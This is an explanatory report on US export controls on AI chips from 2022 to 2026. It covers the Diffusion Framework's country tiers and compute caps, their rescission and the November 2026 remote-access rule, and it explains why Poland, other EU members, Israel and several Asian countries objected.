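# Partner Countries' Objections to US Limits on AI Chip Access

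## Which countries did the United States limit, and how?

US export controls limit which foreign buyers can get the chips used to train and run AI models. The controls began in October 2022 and initially targeted China. In 2023 the US government extended them to some countries it considers friendly, and in January 2025 it announced caps on sales to most of the world, including Poland, Israel, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Several of those governments objected. The US dropped the caps in May 2025 but kept other licence requirements, and in November 2026 it placed new ones on Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

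An AI chip is a processor that can do a huge number of simple multiplications at once, which is most of what an AI model does. Nearly all the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or its smaller American rival AMD. An export licence is the US government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer abroad, often with conditions on who may use it and where. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses the licences. Its stated policy for a destination matters as much as the licence requirement itself, because an application is very likely to succeed under a "presumption of approval" and very unlikely to succeed under a "presumption of denial".

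Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but a shipment from Taiwan to Warsaw or Riyadh still needs American permission because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment, and every advanced AI chip is made using at least one of the three.

### Why Washington restricts friendly countries

One worry is diversion, the resale or smuggling of chips to a buyer barred from having them. Chips are small and expensive, and BIS has few ways to track them once they reach a third country. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. The company denies wrongdoing.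 Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary and found server racks with no GPUs.

A Chinese company can train its model without smuggling chips by renting time on them in a Malaysian or Brazilian data centre and using them over the network. Lawyers call this remote access. For years the controls dealt mainly with physical shipments, so renting remained largely unrestricted.

The third worry is theft of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it can do. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the finished model without paying to train it, so weights stolen from a poorly guarded data centre abroad could be worth more than the chips inside it. In January 2025 BIS put weights under export control for the first time. The control covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10^26 operations,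 according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

### Who needed a licence before 2025

BIS sorts countries into Country Groups. Group A:5 contains the most favoured destinations, and A:6 contains a second set of fairly trusted ones. The D groups are for countries that raise specific concerns. D:1 covers national security, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in both an A group and a D group.

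In October 2023, the US issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6 (BIS, 2023). The rule took effect on 17 November. For most of the countries in this dispute, membership of A:5 or A:6 determined whether the requirement applied. Poland was in A:5, and so was India, which the US had added in 2018. Israel was in D:4 but also in A:6, so it was exempt. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in D:4 but not in A:5 or A:6, so sending them these chips required a licence.

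The same 2023 rule also required a licence, regardless of destination, for any buyer with its headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another D:5 country. This applied even if the buyer itself was in Kuala Lumpur or Frankfurt.

| Country | Country Group | Licence needed for the destination, late 2023 to January 2025 | Class under the January 2025 Framework | Licence needed for the destination, December 2026 |
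|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | A:5 | No | Tier 2 | No |
| India | A:5 | No | Tier 2 | No |
| Israel | A:6 and D:4 | No | Tier 2 | No, on the restored pre-2025 terms |
| UAE | D:4 | Yes | Tier 2 | Subject to a separate UAE rule of July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | Yes | Tier 2 | Yes |
| Singapore | A:6 | No | Tier 2 | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | None of the above | No | Tier 2 | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |

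In January 2025 Poland and India stood to lose the freedom to buy any number of chips without US permission. The Gulf states had needed permission since 2023. For them, a published quota with a presumption of approval was arguably better than waiting for BIS to decide each case, whatever they thought of the quota's size.

### The Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It replaced the various Country Groups with a licence requirement for the entire world, then made exceptions to it. Its opening summary describes these exceptions as a way to ease exports. Commentators soon called the resulting classes of country "tiers".

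Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies with headquarters in those countries could import chips there with few limits. The list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, and Poland and the EU protested. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, where BIS would refuse nearly all license applications. Tier 2 was every other country, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

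Tier 1 treatment depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A Polish company that wanted to fill a data centre in Germany could not simply use the German exemption, because its parent company was in Warsaw.

#### The country cap in numbers

BIS gave each Tier 2 country an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 through 2027. Applications within the allocation had a presumption of approval, and BIS would refuse any that exceeded it.

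TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

The cap applied to total computing power, so a buyer of more powerful chips could get fewer of them. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the time of the announcement, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 36,000 TPP. The allocation was enough for roughly 22,000 B200s.

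The 50,000 H100s that a Tier 2 country could license over three years would need around 80 megawatts of electricity. This estimate assumes that a server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, and adds a quarter for cooling and other overheads. On the same basis, 22,000 B200s, at 14.3 kilowatts per eight-chip server, would need about 50 megawatts. Developers were by then planning single AI campuses of 1,000 megawatts, and Elon Musk's company xAI had put 100,000 H100s, twice the three-year Tier 2 limit, into one site in Memphis during 2024.

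The cap was more than enough for a university supercomputer or for a government that wanted to run models for its own ministries, but far too small for a country that hoped to have a company train frontier models there. It was also the same for every country it covered, regardless of population. India received the same 790 million TPP as Luxembourg, or one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 or 14 in Luxembourg.

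#### Ways around the cap

A government could raise its allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on security and on keeping the technology from China. According to the White House's summary of the rule, signing doubled the cap to about 100,000 of the advanced GPUs of the day.

A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up any of the country's allocation. This exempted most universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

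The largest exceptions were for approved companies. BIS already vetted foreign data centres in advance through its Data Center Validated End User authorisation, which the Framework split in two. A company from a Tier 2 country could apply for "national" status, which allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years in a given country. That is more than six times the country cap, so the cap limited approved companies much less. To pass the vetting, a company had to meet American standards for physical security, cybersecurity, staff and supply chains. BIS gave exporters 120 days before they had to comply with the rule, and a year for three of its security paragraphs.

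"Universal" status was for companies from Tier 1, in practice mostly American cloud firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A company with this status could build data centres in agreed locations without a new authorisation each time, except in arms-embargoed countries, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 and place no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

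A cloud company with computing power equal to two million H100s would have to keep at least 1.5 million of them in Tier 1, including at least a million in the United States. It could place up to 140,000 in Poland, nearly three times Poland's own allocation, and none of them would count against that allocation. The Framework therefore limited the number of chips in Poland much less than the number Poles could own without American vetting. That difference might not bother a minister who cares about cheap cloud services, but it would bother one who wants a national AI industry, and it helps explain the objections in later disputes.

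#### Closed model weights

The Framework's rules on model weights were similar to its rules on chips. Exporting controlled weights to a broad set of countries required a licence, with an exception for companies from favoured places. The control also covered some weights produced outside the United States on chips that depended on American technology. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) presents the chip and weight controls as a single scheme, meant to govern both how much AI spread and under what security conditions. The control did not apply to models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

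### Rescission, and what stayed in force

These caps never stopped a shipment. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Also on 13 May, BIS published guidance on Huawei's AI chips.

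BIS gave two reasons for scrapping the Framework: it would have stifled American innovation and loaded companies with burdensome requirements, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason matches the excluded governments' complaints almost word for word. Those complaints may not have decided the matter, though, because Nvidia and the large cloud companies had also lobbied hard against the rule, and the new administration had its own motives for undoing its predecessor's last big regulation. A later client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions protests from industry and allies together, which is probably all the public evidence supports.

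The law was then unclear for a year and a half. The Framework had merged the older licence requirements into its own worldwide requirement. BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement but had not repealed it, so exporters had to guess how much of the 2023 regime still applied.

On 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test of November 2023 still applied everywhere outside the United States. A chip for a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence, but a chip for a Malaysian-owned company did not, because Malaysia had not been on the list before the Framework and BIS was not enforcing the Framework's additions. Countries that had needed licences before 2025, such as Saudi Arabia, still needed them. BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did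 not have to stop using chips they already had.

The guidance left an obvious gap. The Malaysian-owned company could buy its chips freely and then rent them to the Chinese one.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS moved to close that gap with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with a 60-day comment period. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. BIS also acknowledged that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

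The timing was partly due to Megaspeed. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The first half of the rule covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power, defined as more than 12 million TPP, to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 333 B200s, which would fit in one modest room and draw a little over a megawatt.

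Morrison Foerster's close reading of the text, which seems right, is that the restriction depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, regardless of where the data centre is. A data centre in Warsaw or São Paulo is covered if enough of its customers are Chinese. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes this as a restriction on data centres located in embargoed countries.

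BIS counts "linked" data centres that share workloads as one, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between sites. Using chips bought for local customers to serve Chinese customers later also requires a licence, even if the chips' owner had no part in the original export. The usual allowance for foreign-made equipment with only a small share of American parts does not apply. Centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

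#### The five new countries

The second half goes back to listing destinations. It restores the pre-2025 licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, formally removes most of the Diffusion Framework from the regulations, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says it added these five because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. The rule therefore keeps the Framework's preference for American companies, even though the Framework is no longer in force. For example, Microsoft does not need the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need to fill a data centre in Johor. The rule also affects chip designers from the newly listed countries, by making it harder for foundries and packaging firms to handle their advanced chips.

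Commerce also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. According to Stan, possible penalties include import restrictions, further licence rules and adding offending companies to the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods and rarely get one.

#### How the five responded

A spokesperson for Singapore's government called the country a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law and said the government did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Ng (2026) reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses.

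Thailand hardly objected. Its vice minister for commerce told CNBC that the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to become a transit point for chips going to China, and would look at data-centre companies more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule's text and asking industry about the likely effect on investment.

Malaysia has the most to lose from the limits. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has drawn nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. He also asked Washington to clarify its requirements on licensing and on services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Operators that rent out computing power make their money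 from such services. Johari's ministry had already begun checking with customs whether chips had been re-exported.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim went further on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he told parliament Malaysia would accept a US condition under which American companies that make chips in Malaysia may export them only to the United States. It would not accept any condition that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets. Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule contains neither condition, so Anwar was probably describing demands from the wider trade talks, which he said he had discussed with President Trump in Manila. Still, he gave this answer in a discussion of the chip rule, and it comes closer than any other response to telling Washington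 that it cannot set terms for Malaysia's business with China.

Five days later he called the situation "quite worrying" but under control, and said tens of thousands of jobs could be at stake. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) adds that he had begun talks with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, on a joint response and was seeking a common position among members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc.

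Brazil's presence on the list puzzled Brazilians. The country has no counterpart to Megaspeed, and The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out that the US government never explained the choice. The newsletter's best guess is that the reason is a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém for TikTok, the video platform that the Chinese company ByteDance created. President Lula's government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the limits could affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that it is encouraging through an incentive scheme called Redata. He also notes that the measure is not an embargo, since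 Washington can approve any sale. The Brazilian government may still be uncomfortable needing that approval for a national supercomputer.

### Meanwhile, more chips for China

While partners waited for a replacement for the Framework, the United States relaxed its policy towards China, the country the controls were meant to contain. Until January 2026, applications to sell advanced AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial. On 15 January, BIS (2026) published a rule that changed this to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far ahead of what China could legally buy before.

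The exporter must certify that there is enough of the product for American customers, that making more for China will not take factory capacity away from chips for those customers, and that the Chinese buyer has shown adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their performance.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved the sale of roughly 879,000 chips to Chinese buyers. Deliveries may be far lower, because a licence does not oblige anyone to buy, Nvidia has to find the manufacturing capacity, and Beijing can hold up imports if it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips instead. If all the chips were H200s, six months of approvals for China would be nearly 18 times what the Framework would have allowed Poland or India over three years.

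The comparison with China makes the partners' grievance look somewhat stronger than it is. The caps never took effect, and in December 2026 a Polish or Indian company can buy Nvidia's newest chips in any quantity without a licence, while the January rule does not help a Chinese company buy them. The contrast is sharper for Singapore, Malaysia and the others on the November list, which began to need US permission in the same year that Washington began approving some chip sales to China.

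No partner government appears to have complained publicly about the H200 approvals. The reported Southeast Asian and Brazilian statements of November and December concern reputation, investment, jobs and the meaning of the licence terms, and none mentions the approvals. Perhaps governments about to apply for licences see little to gain from embarrassing the office that grants them.

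## Why did Poland and other EU members object?

The Diffusion Framework put ten EU members in Tier 1: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were under the Tier 2 cap, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). They were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and every country that joined the EU in 2004 or later. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) instead puts Cyprus in Tier 3, because Cyprus is on the US list of arms-embargoed countries.

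The announcement came at an awkward time for Poland, which had just begun its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister for digital affairs, had told parliament days before the announcement that Poland would lead Europe in building AI factories, the EU's name for supercomputing centres that serve AI developers.

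### The first protests

Gawkowski called the decision incomprehensible and said the US had not informed Poland in advance. According to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), he told reporters that the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally".

His deputy, Dariusz Standerski, later described the government's response in written answers to members of parliament. In his answer of 9 March, Standerski (2025) listed meetings with American officials on each of the three days after the announcement. On 14 January, US embassy staff could not say which factors had kept Poland out of Tier 1. On 15 January, a deputy foreign minister complained to the ambassador, Mark Brzezinski, and the Americans promised consultations. On 16 January, officials from three ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The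 Americans suggested that they might review Poland's position but gave no details.

The European Commission's executive vice-president for technology and its trade commissioner had already protested. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they argued that selling chips to the EU without limits was in America's interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". According to Standerski, Virkkunen also telephoned the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to object.

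The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of artificial divisions in the single market and harm to the three countries' AI industries. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, was blunter on his own, calling the decision ungrounded, thoughtless and harmful to the United States itself, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'*. Lithuania's economy minister, Lukas Savickas, asked what his country had done wrong and said that if it could fix something, it should. LRT's *US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls* (2025) reports that he planned to ask the US ambassador the next day.

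### What they objected to

The loudest complaint in Poland was about loyalty. The country hosts American troops, buys large quantities of American weapons and spends a larger share of its economy on defence than any other NATO member. President Andrzej Duda objected that it had nevertheless ended up in a "second basket" of less trusted countries. Jarosław Królewski, the founder of the AI company Synerise, said the classification might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) collects these and other Polish reactions. A larger quota would not have answered this complaint, because Poland would still have been in the lower tier. The headline of Polish Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) grouped the country with Mongolia and Nigeria.

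The Commission and the Baltic governments were more concerned about the single market. Goods are supposed to move freely between EU members, but under the Framework a German distributor would have needed an American licence to resell a large batch of chips to a Polish buyer. Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, give the example of a cloud provider that serves Austrian customers but builds its data centre in Germany to avoid needing a permit. This would have worked for a German or American provider, but an Austrian one would have needed permission in both countries because its headquarters were in Tier 2. The Framework would therefore have favoured some EU companies over others even when they built in the same place.

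Polish officials also told the embassy that Tier 2 status would make the country less attractive to investors. Standerski similarly argued that it was hard to prepare public procurement because a new administration could change countries' tiers at any time, even though the allocations ran to 2027. That worry is reasonable even if the cap is generous.

The direct effect on investment is less clear. Microsoft and Google already had large investments in Poland, and approved American cloud companies could have built data centres there without using any of Poland's allocation. But these companies could place only a limited amount of computing power outside Tier 1, so Poland would have had to compete for it with the other Tier 2 countries. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), published by PISM, a Warsaw foreign-policy institute, predicted that the limits would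 hinder new data centres.

### Do Washington's criteria explain the list?

The US did give general reasons for its choice of countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the 18 allies have "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems that match US security and foreign-policy interests. The rule, which Gibson Dunn quotes, gives much the same two criteria, namely that the governments had acted to prevent diversion and that their ecosystems would encourage firms to use advanced AI for common interests.

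The diversion criterion does little to explain why some EU members were in Tier 1 and others in Tier 2. All 27 apply the same regulation on exports of dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), although national authorities issue the licences and enforce the rules. BIS also had Poland in Country Group A:5, its most favoured group. Gibson Dunn attributes the division to Washington's belief that Tier 2 governments had not yet adopted the kind of controls on AI chips and computing power that Tier 1 governments had. If that is right, American officials could have told the Polish government which controls were missing.

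Krzysztof Szczucki, a Polish member of parliament, asked whether the reason was that Poland had not passed a law to exclude "high-risk vendors" from its networks, a term that usually refers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In his answer of 2 March, Standerski (2025) described Poland's cybersecurity spending and agencies but did not address the missing law. Softness towards China would not explain Lithuania's place in Tier 2, however, because Lithuania had let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name in 2021 and lost most of its exports to China as a result.

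The criterion about ecosystems fits the list better. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands make advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them. Ireland is not in NATO, but it hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies. But Israel, which has one of the world's stronger AI industries, was in Tier 2, while New Zealand was in Tier 1, possibly because of old intelligence ties. Neither published criterion fully explains the list, and using both still leaves a lot to judgement.

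Standerski rightly complained that nobody would explain that judgement. He told Reuters in March 2025 that the outgoing administration had been unable to give Poland "a specific reason", as Erling reported. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the Commission, likewise told the European Parliament on 19 February that the US had "simply not given us an explanation for their choice", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*. Some American supporters of strict controls also wanted clearer rules. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, asked BIS to define its criteria for preventing diversion and to relax the limits on allies that met them.

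### Would the cap have limited Poland?

Poland had around 5,000 advanced GPUs in January 2025, most of them in universities and research centres, according to PISM. The cap would have let it import about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, about ten times the number of advanced GPUs it already had. Some Polish coverage mistakenly described this total as an annual limit.

Planned purchases were also well below Poland's cap. In his answer of 16 February, Standerski (2025) described three projects: an AI factory at the Cyfronet computing centre in Kraków, further AI factories, for which a centre in Poznań was the leading candidate, and a Polish share in LUMI AI, a supercomputer due in Finland in 2026. He gave some budgets but no chip counts. The government planned to spend about 200 million zloty (€47 million) on the further AI factories in 2026. Poland's contribution to LUMI AI was €10 million,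 and the machine's chips would not have counted against Poland's cap because Finland was in Tier 1.

The budgets give a rough upper limit on the number of chips. The table below assumes that an H100 costs €35,000 and a newer B200 costs €60,000, including a share of the server, and that the government spends all the money on hardware. It also includes Poland's AI Fund, which was due to receive 4.5 billion zloty in 2025. Notes from Poland reported that most of this was EU money and that not all of it was for AI.

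| Polish computing | H100-equivalents | Share of the 50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in January 2025 | about 5,000 | 10% |
| 2026 budget for further AI factories | at most 1,300–1,800 | 3–4% |
| Entire AI Fund for 2025 | at most 30,000–40,000 | 60–80% |
| One EU "gigafactory" of 100,000 chips | 100,000–230,000 | 200–460% |

The cap would therefore not have stopped anything the Polish government had budgeted for, and Polish officials and companies mostly agreed. Standerski said that Poland was using less than 10% of the limit and that the cap would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026. In PTI's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), Polish computing professionals asked for a place in the first category but acknowledged that the limits did not affect any specific AI project. Lithuania's largest importer of Nvidia products told LRT (2025) that the restrictions would not affect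 it "in any way".

The last row of the table is the exception. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans for gigafactories, much larger AI data centres with around 100,000 of the latest chips each. Poland and the Baltic states later bid jointly to host one. A single site would have needed at least twice Poland's chip allocation. A Polish operator with "national" approved status could still have built it, but would first have had to pass an American security review.

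Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, thought the rule meant that countries like Poland should forget about developing their own superintelligence. His reading was close to the stated purpose. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set even the limits for approved Tier 2 companies about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need. No Polish company was close to training such a model in early 2025, so Poland stood to lose the option of doing so later.

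The government's conduct also suggests that status mattered more to it than chips. A member of parliament asked Standerski what the ministry had done to get the cap raised to 100,000, which the US offered to any government that signed a security agreement. He listed meetings and protests, but no request for that agreement. She also asked whether Poland had prepared any controls to offer Washington as a guarantee, and he described none. Signing might have looked like accepting second-tier status, which could explain why Poland did not seek the agreement. No other country appears to have signed either. The official list of countries with the higher allocation was still empty in July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), though by then BIS had stopped enforcing the rule.

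### Lobbying and relief

Polish ministers expected the Trump administration to be more accommodating. Gawkowski discussed the curbs with Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, and by March Standerski had told reporters that talks were "very constructive" and that Poland had a "big chance" of reaching Tier 1. Microsoft and other technology companies were also urging the administration to ease the rule for allies.

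Some in Washington wanted to keep the tiers and move a few countries up. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, published a proposal by Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel to promote Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania at the Munich Security Conference that February. They argued that the four were front-line states with good records on export controls, and that promoting them would encourage them to spend more on defence.

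Promoting four countries would have addressed the insult to Poland but not the Commission's objection, because 13 EU members would still have been in Tier 2. Poland was in an odd position because it also held the EU presidency. It was asking for a better classification for itself while encouraging the Commission to get the restrictions lifted for everyone.

The rescission in May 2025 settled both. A spokesperson said the Commission was pleased, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*. In Poland, five days before a presidential election, politicians argued over who deserved the credit. Gawkowski pointed to months of government lobbying. Karol Nawrocki, the opposition-backed candidate, had recently met Trump and said he had urged White House officials to reverse the rule, as The Washington Times (2025) reported in a piece favourable to him. Polish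 Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025) reports that the broadcaster's Washington correspondent, Marek Wałkuski, dismissed the idea that Nawrocki's meeting had played any part. There is no public evidence that any Polish effort decided the matter.

Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski took a calmer view than his colleagues had in January. PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland* reports that he had discussed the chips with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and was glad of the result, but called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said the quota had been five times what Poland needed. It was easier to play down the dispute once the US had decided to lift the restrictions, but his figure fits the other estimates.

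### Chinese suppliers or European capacity?

In January 2025, Polish industry experts warned that the limits might push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to Polish Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). No European government appears to have turned to those suppliers. They had little reason to, because the cap was far above demand and China had no good substitute. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* judged that Poland and the Baltic states would feel "bitterly" slighted, but that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was at least one or two generations behind.

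The EU moved closer to the American position in August 2025, when it said in a joint statement with the US that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would work to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers* describes the provisions as indirect references to China. The statement was part of a trade deal that the EU negotiated under threat of tariffs, so it is weak evidence of goodwill and better evidence that European governments still wanted American chips.

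EU members were also spending heavily on their own computing capacity. At the Paris summit, less than a month after the Framework, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced plans to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for France. Modern Diplomacy's *Closed Door or New Opportunity* (2025) treats the export limits as a reason for Europe to seek technological independence, but asks whether Nvidia would receive much of the money. European data centres that use Nvidia chips are still subject to American export rules.

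The EU has since proposed a Chips Act 2.0 that would extend state aid to the whole semiconductor supply chain and prioritize AI chips, according to the *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's trade association. A companion law on cloud computing and AI would help create demand for chips made in the EU.

Some Europeans did connect the caps with this spending. EU authorities and AI specialists feared the limits could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). The Polish MEP Michał Kobosko discussed the US limits and the gigafactories together in Poland Insight's *Europe announces massive investments in artificial intelligence*.

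But the policy is older than the caps. The EU adopted its first Chips Act in 2023, and Gawkowski promised Polish AI factories before the US published the Framework. The stated aim in 2026 is to reduce strategic dependencies in general, so the caps probably mainly strengthened an existing argument. A more recent US restriction, a temporary block on foreign access to Anthropic's models, prompted members of the European Parliament to question Europe's reliance on American AI in July 2026, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

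## Why did Israel and India object?

Israeli and Indian companies could import AI chips without a US licence until the Diffusion Framework put both countries in Tier 2. Israel complained more loudly, partly because its defence ministry wanted the chips too. The Indian government said little in public, and most of the criticism in India was about large data centres.

### Israel's first reactions

On the day the rule was announced, unnamed sources in Israel's technology industry said that it could end the country's ability to compete in AI and that every processor would need separate American approval, according to CTech's *Israel faces AI crisis under new US export regulations*. They were wrong about the approvals, because a buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* reports that Yair Geva, a lawyer at the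 Israeli firm Herzog Fox & Neeman, said most orders were smaller than this. The supercomputer that the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, was planning for universities and companies was also below the limit, at about 1,000 GPUs.

The fear of losing foreign investment was more reasonable. Israel, like Poland, would have had to compete with the other Tier 2 countries for the limited computing power that American cloud companies could place outside Tier 1. Nvidia was planning a half-billion-dollar server farm in Israel, according to The Jewish Press (2025).

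Israelis also found the classification insulting because they help design the chips. Nvidia's Israeli research centre grew out of Mellanox, a local networking company that Nvidia bought, and Intel designs and makes chips in the country. Ynet's *Left out of the future* called Israel integral to America's "technological spearhead". Israel could also make Poland's complaint, which was about military loyalty.

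The Knesset, Israel's parliament, held an emergency committee session on the rule and on Israel's position in AI. Lieutenant Colonel Elad Dvir, who headed the defence ministry's AI branch, told the committee that the ministry was already speeding up chip purchases to complete them before the restrictions took effect. "We are gradually losing our security independence," he said, according to CTech's *Israel moves swiftly to acquire AI chips before Biden export limits*. He added that Israel had begun talks with the US about the problem the year before. The talks had produced a joint declaration on AI, but the rule still placed Israel in Tier 2.

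Much of the session was about the Israeli government's own failings. Michael Eisenberg, a partner at the venture capital fund Aleph, accused it of amateurism and said Israel was "not yet in the game". Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade, doubted that any of the next trillion-dollar chip companies would be Israeli. Ziv Katzir, the head of a national forum on research infrastructure, wanted a computer in the world's top 50, which would probably have fitted under the cap, and saw no need for one in the top 10.

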